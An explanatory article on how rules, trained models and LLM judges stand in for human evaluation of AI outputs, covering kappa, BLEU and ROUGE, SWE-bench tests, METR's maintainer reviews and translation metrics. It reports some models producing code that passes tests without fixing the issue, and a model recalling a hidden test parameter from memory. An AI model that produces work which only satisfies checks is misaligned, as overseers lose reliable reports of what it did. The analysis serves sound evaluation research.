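# Replacing Human Feedback with Rules, Trained Models and LLM Judges in AI Evaluation

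## What does it mean to replace human feedback in evaluation?

In AI development, evaluation means deciding whether a system's outputs are good. There is rarely one right way to translate a text, summarize it or reply to a customer, so developers long relied on people to read outputs and rate them. Software now does much of this work. Developers write tests in code, train models to predict the ratings people would have given, and prompt large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) to grade outputs against written instructions. Anything that scores outputs in place of a person is an *automatic evaluator*.

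The shift has gone furthest in research and model training. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use LLM verdicts to compare models, curate synthetic training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which scores a system's attempts and trains it to get higher scores. Public rankings also depend on LLM verdicts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one test in which a single LLM compares outputs in pairs and another in which three LLMs vote.

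Companies that ship products have been slower to replace human evaluators. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed builders of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Among the 31 respondents who had deployed systems and answered the question on evaluation, 74% had people checking outputs, 52% used an LLM and 42% used rules (they could pick several). The sample is small and dates from 2025, but *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes much the same pattern. Practitioners want automated evaluation that scales, but for now they rely on their own intuition, user feedback and expert opinion.

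### The evaluation loop and the people in it

Evaluation is a loop in which a system produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, developers change the system, and the scoring starts again. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, an essay for practitioners, models the steps on the scientific method. Developers read real inputs and outputs and label a sample, ideally with about as many failures as successes. They then guess why the failures happened. For example, the system may have retrieved the wrong document, or its instructions may conflict. They change a prompt, a component or the whole model, and measure whether defects fell. They keep the change if it worked and go back to the errors if it didn't.

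Three groups of people can score a model's outputs: users, paid raters and domain experts. Users know what they wanted, but most of them never comment. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes user feedback as useful for finding unanticipated problems, but sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe failures, with little explanation of what went wrong. Paid raters follow written instructions and will label as many outputs as the budget allows, but they are judging answers to someone else's problem. Domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, can tell whether an answer is correct, but they cost the most.

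The choice of human annotators affects what the labels mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss the task of finding text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists are good at recognising the linguistic patterns, members of the groups have experience that the sociolinguists may lack, and crowdworkers are cheapest but may need more training. A team automating "human feedback" therefore has to specify which people's feedback it means to replace.

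### Three kinds of automatic evaluator

Suppose a shop has an assistant that answers refund emails.

A *rule-based check* is a fixed test or formula written in code. It can confirm that the order number in the reply exists, that the refund is under the limit and that the payment system has recorded it.

A *trained evaluator* is a model trained on past human ratings to predict the rating of a new output. For example, a model trained on a few thousand old replies and the scores customers gave them could estimate the score for a new reply. If developers train the evaluator on people's preferences between outputs and then use it as a training signal, it is a *reward model*.

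An *LLM judge* is a large language model that developers prompt to score or compare outputs against stated criteria. A *criterion* is one quality the output should have, and a *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted. For example, the judge could check whether a reply to a customer acknowledges their frustration and explains the decision clearly.

The checks measure different things, so teams tend to combine them. Anthropic gives the example of a refund case with a rubric for empathy, clarity and fidelity to the shop's policy, a database check that the refund went through, and a check that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than $100. A judge that reads only the agent's email would pass a warm, clear message about a refund that was never issued.

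### The argument for substitution

Human review is slow, and expert review can be especially slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts compared pairs of deliverables such as reports and spreadsheets, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results used nine comparisons per task on 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons for each model. That is about a working year of expert time per model, unless experts graded several models in one sitting.

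Human feedback is also expensive and slow. According to *Metric Match* (2026), an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, and a task can take several hours. RAND, the research institute, identifies the cost and slowness of expert grading as the constraint on evaluating LLMs at scale. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which LLM evaluation took 96% less time than evaluation by human experts.

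Slow scoring delays every other step in the loop. *Getting started with automated evaluations* (Zhang, 2024) reports teams making more than 50 updates a day once they had automatic scoring. Zhang was writing for Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, with 50 updates a day, rereading 30 refund replies after each update at two minutes per reply would take the shop 50 hours a day.

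People are inconsistent as well. The GDPval experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), human reviewers working alone were right 67.9% of the time about whether one agent had completed its task, compared with 75.6% for an LLM judge and 82.1% for the two together. The paper gives no significance tests, so the ranking is provisional, but it is reason enough not to assume that the human reviewer is right. Human raters can also be very consistent. Nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, close to perfect. Replacing those raters with something cheaper would save time but hardly improve consistency.

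Replacing human feedback also assumes that people can write down how they judge. Zhang writes that whatever you can ask a person to evaluate, "you can (at least partially) encode into an LLM evaluator". Even crude rules capture something. Zhang suggests using a word count to approximate conciseness, and a search for the word "sorry" to approximate tone or usefulness. A question for a reviewer, such as "is this reply polite?", is already part of a written criterion. Completing the criterion also helps engineers agree on what the system should do. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about how the system should treat an edge case. They have to resolve that difference when they write a test for it.

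Replacing human graders with LLM judges seems to have worked at Descript, which makes video-editing software. The company needed to know whether its editing agent broke anything, did what the user asked and did it well. Anthropic says the company started with manual grading and then moved to LLM judges, with criteria from the product team and periodic checks against human grading.

Replacing human feedback "at least partially" can still mean replacing only a small part of it. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* also cites Ahmed and colleagues, who found that LLMs could do 9% to 33% of manual annotation in software engineering without a statistically significant change in agreement between raters, provided the models' confidence determined which items they handled. Zhang concedes that there is no replacement for human review. Pan and colleagues found that, among the teams they interviewed,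 every team using an LLM judge paired it with human reviewers.

### The chain from wants to scores

An evaluation moves from what users want to what people say when asked, then to the criteria a team writes down, and finally to what the evaluator scores. What users want is the *target* of the evaluation. The score is a *proxy*, the measurable quantity that developers use in place of the target. The case for replacing human feedback depends on each step preserving enough of what came before it, and any step can fail to do so even when the others succeed.

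Evaluation of the refund emails can go wrong in the ratings, the criteria or the judge. A customer might sincerely give five stars to a friendly reply that promises a refund, then never receive the money. The rating reflects how the email read, but the customer wanted the refund. If raters complain that replies sound cold, the team might choose the wrong criterion and require an apology in every reply, only to find that the replies still sound cold. Even if the team sensibly requires the explanation to match the refund policy, the judge might approve a reply that cites a plausible clause the policy doesn't contain.

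Anthropic reports real failures of the last two sorts. In a test about booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but it failed under the written criteria. On CORE-Bench, another benchmark, the same model first scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults in the benchmark. One check applied a reasonable criterion wrongly, rejecting the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs and a less restrictive software setup around the model, the score was 95%.

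Social scientists have worked on this problem for decades, in measuring things like democracy or ideology. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from Adcock and Collier (2001) with four levels: a *background concept*, meaning everything people might understand by a term; a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition; the *instruments* that measure it; and the *measurements* they produce. The framework separates two disputes that teams often treat as one. The conceptual dispute is about whether the definition is the one we want, and the operational dispute is about whether our instruments measure what we defined. Customers and support staff can help decide what makes a good refund reply, which is a conceptual question, without reading any code. In practice that discussion often never happens. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science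 Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the paper with further co-authors, observe that AI researchers and practitioners seem to jump from the vague concept straight to the instrument.

In this framework, human annotators are one possible instrument, like a classifier or a scoring rule, so "what people say when asked" needs its own link in the chain. A human rating is already a proxy for what users want, and an evaluator that reproduces the ratings perfectly will also reproduce their gaps.

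How well a score tracks its target can also change. People's criteria may change as they grade outputs (*criteria drift*), and developers may optimise for a score so heavily that the target stops improving or gets worse (*overoptimisation*).

### Measuring agreement with people

Most evidence on automatic evaluators comes from having people and the evaluator label the same outputs, then comparing the labels. This comparison tests how closely the evaluator matches people's labels, but it cannot show whether those labels reflect what users want.

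The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be badly misleading. If people approve 90 of 100 refund replies and an evaluator approves all 100, raw agreement is 90%, even though the evaluator caught none of the 10 replies that people rejected.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

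κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater approved at random at their own overall rate. In the example, people approve 90% and the evaluator 100%, so by chance both would approve 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 of the time and both would reject 0.1 × 0 = 0 of the time. That gives p_e = 0.9 and κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none beyond chance, and negative values mean less than chance. *Demo* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement between human annotators.

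Two further rates show where an evaluator goes wrong. The *pass rate on good outputs* is the share of human-approved outputs that the evaluator also approves, and the *reject rate on bad outputs* is the share of human-rejected outputs that it also rejects. All three evaluators below have the same raw agreement on the shop's 100 replies:

| Evaluator | Good replies passed (of 90) | Bad replies rejected (of 10) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
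|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% | 0 |
| Lenient | 85 (94%) | 5 (50%) | 90% | 0.44 |
| Strict | 80 (89%) | 10 (100%) | 90% | 0.62 |

The strict evaluator raises ten false alarms, and the lenient one lets five bad replies through. Which is better depends on how much a bad reply harms the shop compared with a wasted check, so kappa alone is not enough to choose between them.

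Published results also show that raw agreement can mislead when most labels are the same. *Demo* had three LLMs label medical answers with identical prompts. For one category, whether an answer pointed to a resource, the models had high percentage agreement but low kappa because the labels were so lopsided. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all categories. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* reviews an early test of gpt-3.5-turbo as a judge of summaries. The model passed over 95% of the factually consistent summaries but caught only 30% to 60% of the inconsistent ones. It is long out of date, but a team with mostly good outputs would miss this kind of bias towards approval if it looked only at raw agreement.

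GDPval's grader also looks further from matching its experts once chance agreement is subtracted. The researchers trained a model to make the same pairwise comparisons as the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. If either deliverable is equally likely to win, a coin toss would agree with an expert half the time, so the grader's agreement is 16 points above chance, about three quarters of the experts' 21. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

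Human reviewers should also be compared with a reviewer who gives every task the same verdict. In the business-agent study, the published figures imply that the agent completed about a third of its tasks, so marking every task "not completed" would have been right about 67% of the time, almost exactly the human reviewers' 67.9%. That approach would have identified none of the completed tasks, whereas the human reviewers identified 73% of them and the LLM judge 54%. But the human reviewers rejected only about 65% of the uncompleted tasks, compared with the judge's 87%.

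## How far do written rules and tests go?

Rule-based checks are the cheapest substitute for human feedback and the easiest to inspect. A developer can rerun one after every change and, when an output fails, read the code to see why. But someone has to decide beforehand exactly what counts as a pass. This is quick for some qualities, but for others even teams of experienced engineers have got it wrong.

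### Checks on form

Suppose the shop's assistant has to pass each decision to the payment system as structured data, with an order number, an amount and a verdict. A *schema* is a written description of that structure. A schema check first tries to read the output as data, then confirms that every required field is present, that the amount is a number and not the words "forty dollars", and that the verdict is one of the permitted values, say "refund", "refuse" or "escalate". Few would object to rejecting an output that fails any of these steps, since the payment system couldn't use it. But an output that sends $40 to the wrong customer still passes if it is in the right format.

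Some instructions about prose are just as easy to verify. A program can count words to enforce "reply in under 100 words", or search the text to enforce "include the phrase 'your order number'". The team still has to make small decisions, such as whether "five-day" counts as one word or two, or whether "two weeks" satisfies a rule that every reply must mention the 14-day returns window. Whoever writes the check picks an answer, and the check applies it to every reply whether or not a customer would care.

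How well a counting rule works depends largely on whether the counted property is itself the goal. Length is the goal when replies go out as text messages with a length limit, but it is only a proxy when the manager wants concise replies, since a 90-word reply can still be wordy. Zhang's search for "sorry" has the same weakness, since "We're sorry you feel that way" would pass.

### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

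Translations and summaries have many good versions, so a program can't check an output against a single right answer. Overlap formulas instead score each output by the words and phrases it shares with one or more good versions written by people, called *references*. The scores still depend on human judgment, but people supply it only once, when they write the references. Developers can then score any number of systems without further human work.

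BLEU, which dates from 2002, does this for machine translation. It counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it computes the precision p_n, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in a reference. A repeated word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so "refund refund refund" gets one match out of three against a sentence that contains the word once. BLEU then combines the four precisions:

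BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the *brevity penalty*, equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Without it, a system could get high precision by writing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference.

Now take the reference "The refund will arrive within five days" and the wrong answer "The refund will not arrive within five days". The wrong answer shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 two-word runs, 3 of its 6 three-word runs and 1 of its 5 four-word runs. It is longer than the reference, so it pays no brevity penalty:

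BLEU = (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = (1/16)^(1/4) = 0.5

"Expect your money back by Friday" is a good answer if the shop sends the refund on a Monday, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference answer.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar measures for summaries. ROUGE is "recall-oriented", meaning that it measures how much of the reference appears in the output, while BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference. ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between, and ROUGE-W gives extra credit for unbroken runs. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts. The wrong answer scores even better here because it contains every word of the reference in the original order. Its recall is perfect for single words, the longest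 shared sequence and word pairs, and drops only to 5 out of 6 for two-word runs.

| Output | Words found in the reference | BLEU | Share of the reference's words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund will not arrive within five days | 7 of 8 | 0.50 | 7 of 7 |
| The refund will arrive | 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 4 of 7 |
| Expect your money back by Friday | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 7 |

The middle row is true but incomplete, and it loses to a flat contradiction on both measures.

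BLEU is meant for whole test sets rather than single sentences, so it pools its counts over the set. It can also use several references. If the shop added "Expect your money back by Friday" as a second reference, that answer's score would rise from 0 to 1. BLEU's designers reported that it correlated highly with human judgments of translation quality. This is believable for comparing systems over many sentences, because a system whose output shares more phrases with professional translations is probably better, provided stray "nots" are about equally rare in both systems. But a high correlation over many sentences doesn't help a shop decide whether to send a particular email. The formula also can't give a wrong "not" more weight than a harmless synonym, which later metrics try to fix by learning from human ratings.

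### Unit tests

Software developers avoid the problem of wording with *unit tests*, which run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. For example, a test might request a $120 refund from the shop's refund code when the limit is $100, and check that the code rejects it. Two programs can both pass even if they share no code. The test's author still has to choose the expected result carefully, as the over-precise CORE-Bench check showed.

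Tests have become the standard way to score AI systems that write code. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem started as an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) that a developer resolved with a *pull request* (a proposed change to the project's code). The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution must pass all the tests, including some that failed on the old code and check that the issue is fixed, and others that already passed and check that nothing else broke.

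Building such a benchmark takes a lot of human work. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers checked 1,699 problems, with three developers examining each one, and threw out more than two thirds. After that, anyone can score a new model for the cost of running it.

The tests replace code review. In an open-source project, the *maintainers*, who are responsible for the code, read each pull request and either merge it into the project or ask for changes. So a natural way to judge the tests is to ask whether maintainers would merge the code that passes.

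### Code that passes the tests and fails review

In its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real issues to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, both large and well-kept projects. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR then ran the tests from the original human pull requests, which the agent hadn't seen, and the agent's code passed 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points).

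Next, METR staff picked one attempt per task at random and read 15 of them, having no time for the other three. They asked whether a project could merge the code without substantial extra work. For all 15 the answer was no. They sorted what was wrong into five kinds of problem, and an attempt could have several:

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
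| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests identified which attempts got the core function right. On everything else, attempts that passed look about as bad as attempts that failed, and all 15 had at least three of the five problems. Only four attempts passed, so each one moves the right-hand column by 25 points, and the exact percentages mean little. But the pattern is expected, since the projects' tests didn't check documentation or style.

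One task asked for a function that splits text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version worked exactly like the human's and passed a thorough set of tests. But it was longer, repeated unnecessary checks and didn't use a helper function the project already had, and the agent hadn't written proper tests or documentation. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had been given, while the human's returned nothing. The agent's function passed the tests, but they didn't cover this difference. The issue didn't specify which behavior was right, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure.

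In a third task, however, the tests were useful. The agent had to add support for a new kind of type definition to hypothesis, a tool that generates test data. The agent's few lines of code looked sensible but ignored any custom rule that a user had registered for such a type. Two of the human-written tests caught this.

METR staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring an attempt up to a mergeable standard, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These figures imply about 48 minutes for attempts that failed, so attempts that passed needed less work. Still, 26 minutes is a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff, who don't maintain either project, made them by comparing each attempt with the human solution.

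These two projects also have unusually high standards. A throwaway script needs no documentation, and tests might cover nearly everything its user wants. METR used a basic agent and thinks better prompts might have closed some of the gap.

The follow-up in March 2026 addressed the most obvious weakness, that METR staff were standing in for maintainers. METR (2026) paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. In the main comparison, METR used only patches that had passed the tests and counted every patch that had failed them as one the maintainers would reject.

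METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the most that any author could expect from these reviewers and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

After that adjustment, maintainer acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average (standard error 2.7), compared with about 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, which suggests that how well passing the tests predicts acceptance depends on the project.

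The maintainers might have recognised some of the human patches, since the projects had already merged them. If that raised the 68% baseline, METR divided by too large a number in its adjustment, and the true gap is somewhat narrower. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were much lower.

Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. The more worrying rejections were of patches that broke other code or didn't fix the issue, because the tests are meant to catch those faults. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also produced more patches that, according to the maintainers, passed the tests without fixing the issue.

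METR converted the results into the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is confident that the difference is large but less sure of the individual estimates, because SWE-bench problems don't vary much in length.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. They had one attempt, whereas a human contributor gets comments and tries again, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed the code without the automatic checks they normally run. METR did make approval easier in one respect, by telling reviewers to overlook missing tests.

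The study is also becoming dated. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. METR estimated that the gap was growing by 9.6 points a year, but this trend was not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time. This evidence is too weak to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

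*Merged, Not Measured*, a preprint from September 2026, examines pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster, along with the tests the agents wrote for them. More than a third of the fixes changed some tests, but only one in nine included a performance test. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show an improvement. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the speed-up on the main workload, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Review had missed the problem in those 9 as well. A timing test that maintainers could rerun would have been a better check on speed than reading the code.

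### Tests that reject correct code

The tests described so far have been too lenient. Tests can also be too strict, which is hard to notice because a correct answer marked wrong looks like any other failure.

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified but stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

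One problem required a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams would show certain type information. The original developer had written a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. A model that fixed the diagrams correctly but chose a different name would fail at the import, before any diagram was checked. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the model is given the description of only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

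The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI picked for the audit because a strong model kept failing them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 were not audited. Even so, 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's finding also seems to conflict with METR's. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. The two findings likely differ because the organisations examined different kinds of failure. Most failed patches fail because the code doesn't work, but OpenAI audited the problems that a strong model still failed. Once such a model has solved nearly everything solvable, the remaining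 problems are disproportionately the ones with bad tests. If so, METR's assumption was reasonable for the models it studied but becomes less safe as models improve.

A bad test can also favor a model that remembers the answer over one that works only from the task description. SWE-bench problems come from public code, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework in question.

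OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but had withdrawn the recommendation by July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Because both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, neither could find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

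Some tasks were too hard to pass because their tests demanded particular implementation details, or because their prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Others were too easy because their tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers flagged this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents flagged it in 4.1%. A single score therefore mixes both kinds of task. The best models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from them, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

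OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a motive to find fault with questions its models get wrong. But the published examples are easy to check, and its explanation makes sense. The developers who wrote these tests wanted to confirm that one particular change worked, so they had no reason to allow for solutions that nobody had proposed. Benchmark builders later used the same tests to grade every model.

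### Which judgements suit a rule

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has made one of the more careful attempts to sort judgements between rules and other methods. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks come from the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote down what would make a pull request mergeable in their own project and marked which requirements were essential. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

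Fixed checks handle much of this. Tests cover behaviour, and commands confirm that the project still builds and meets its style rules. A program can also limit which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add, which catches an agent that changes far more than the task requires. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail. That check would have exposed the 17 performance fixes whose tests passed with or without the fix.

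Lu and colleagues use an LLM to judge readability and whether code follows the project's preferred design. On complex tasks, they also have an LLM adapt the tests before they run, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because of a function's name. This would deal with the `get_annotation` problem, but it requires trusting a model to change the tests without letting incorrect solutions pass.

One of their examples shows why tests can't catch every problem, however many a team writes. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so no test of what the program prints today could tell the two versions apart. The maintainers' criteria still rule out this approach, because if someone later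 changes where warnings go, only the first line of each will move.

Writing criteria at this level takes a lot of time. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. During that time, they also tested the checks by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. A team could do the same for a refund check in an afternoon. Cognition claims that its benchmark gives far fewer wrong verdicts than SWE-bench Pro, but this comes from the company's own analysis of tasks it keeps private, and Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

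These cases suggest that a rule can replace a reviewer only if the requirement is explicit and can be checked from something a program can observe. A requirement is explicit if whoever produces the output could have known about it. The limit on refunds meets this condition if it appears in the assistant's instructions, but the name `get_annotation` existed only in the tests. A program can check whether the payment system has a record of the refund, but the system has no record of whether the customer understood the explanation.

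Finally, the requirement has to be stable, both over time and across different good outputs. A $100 limit is the same for every customer, and if the shop changes its policy, someone only has to edit one number. A list of approved apologies becomes outdated as soon as the assistant finds a better way to apologise. Standards for code may also be less stable than they look, since METR points out that maintainers could change what they accept as agents write and review more of it.

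Where a requirement meets all three conditions, a rule is often better than a person, because a person checking order numbers will be tired by the fiftieth email. A single failed check can also be enough to reject a response. If the payment system has no record of the refund, the response fails however kind the email is. A pass is much less informative, because the assistant can quote a real order number, stay under the limit, record the payment and finish in 80 words, and still refund the shoes when the customer was complaining about the coat.

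## Can a model trained on past ratings predict the next one?

Customers can rate how helpful a refund reply is in seconds without explaining why, but few people could write a rule for judging it. A trained evaluator learns from those ratings instead of written criteria.

### From ratings to a prediction

Suppose the shop has 1,000 old replies, each with a star rating from the customer. The team sets aside 200 at random and works with the other 800.

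The model first turns each reply into numbers. *Features* are properties that someone has chosen to measure, such as the reply's length or whether it grants the refund. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a neural network computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings capture more of the text than features do, but they are harder to inspect because no single number in the list has an obvious meaning.

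The team then fits a model by choosing the weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, usually by minimising the average squared error. With two features, the result might be:

predicted stars = 2 + 0.01 × (number of words) + 1 × (refund granted)

The last term is 1 if the reply grants the refund and 0 if it doesn't, so a 100-word reply that grants one gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 stars. Finally, the team predicts the 200 *held-out* ratings, which weren't used in the fitting, and compares the predictions with the real ratings. If they are close, the shop can start scoring new replies without asking anyone to rate them.

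But padding that reply to 200 words would raise its predicted rating to 5 stars. Staff may have written more when they had taken the trouble to solve the problem, and customers probably liked that rather than the length itself. The held-out test can't detect this, because the same staff also wrote the 200 replies in it.

### Essay scoring

Automated essay scoring systems have predicted human grades from past ones since the 1960s. Ellis Page, who built an early system called Project Essay Grade, distinguished "trins", intrinsic qualities such as good diction, from "proxes", measurable stand-ins such as average word length. Later systems, including e-rater from the testing company ETS, used more sophisticated features of grammar, vocabulary and organisation, but still weighted them to match human grades.

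Models trained on past ratings have often predicted new ones well. In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine scoring engines on eight sets of school essays and found that the best agreed with human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, objected that the engines' scores largely reflected essay length.

In 2014, Perelman and a group of students built BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One commercial scoring product gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6.

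Few students write essays like BABEL's, so its scores don't refute the agreement figures for ordinary essays, but they do suggest why agreement was so high. Students who could write long, well-formed sentences with unusual words usually had something to say as well, so an engine could match the graders without assessing whether an essay made sense. ETS researchers later developed a detector for BABEL essays, but only after Perelman had shown them what to look for.

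### Translation metrics

COMET, a family of translation metrics, uses embeddings instead of hand-picked features. COMET-22 combines embeddings of the source text, the translation and a human reference into a score. Its developers fitted it to human ratings, mostly from the 2017 to 2019 editions of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Unlike BLEU, it could give "Expect your money back by Friday" a high score, because a translation can be close to the reference in meaning without sharing any words with it. A related metric, COMETKiwi, doesn't need a reference.

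WMT tests metrics against fresh human ratings every year. Trained metrics had done well for several years, but in 2025 they fell behind much simpler metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how well metrics agreed with human raters in two ways. At the *system* level, they checked whether a metric and the raters agreed on which of two translation systems was better, and with similar confidence. At the *segment* level, they checked whether a metric ranked different translations of the same passage in the same order as the raters did.

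The 2026 figures below come from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent report that reproduces WMT's results for eight language pairs. The 2025 figures cover 14 pairs.

| Metric | Basis of the score | 2025 systems | 2025 segments | 2026 systems | 2026 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Runs of characters shared with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings, uses a reference | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
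| COMETKiwi | Trained on human ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| A leading LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | Prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

WMT changed both the language pairs and the segment-level measure between the two years, so the figures are only comparable within a column.

In 2025, the overlap formulas BLEU (0.770 and 0.543) and chrF both scored higher than COMET-22 on both measures. COMETKiwi did worse than even a control model that read only the translation, without the source or a reference, and scored 0.572 and 0.494. The control model could not measure whether a translation was faithful, only whether it resembled translations that people had rated highly.

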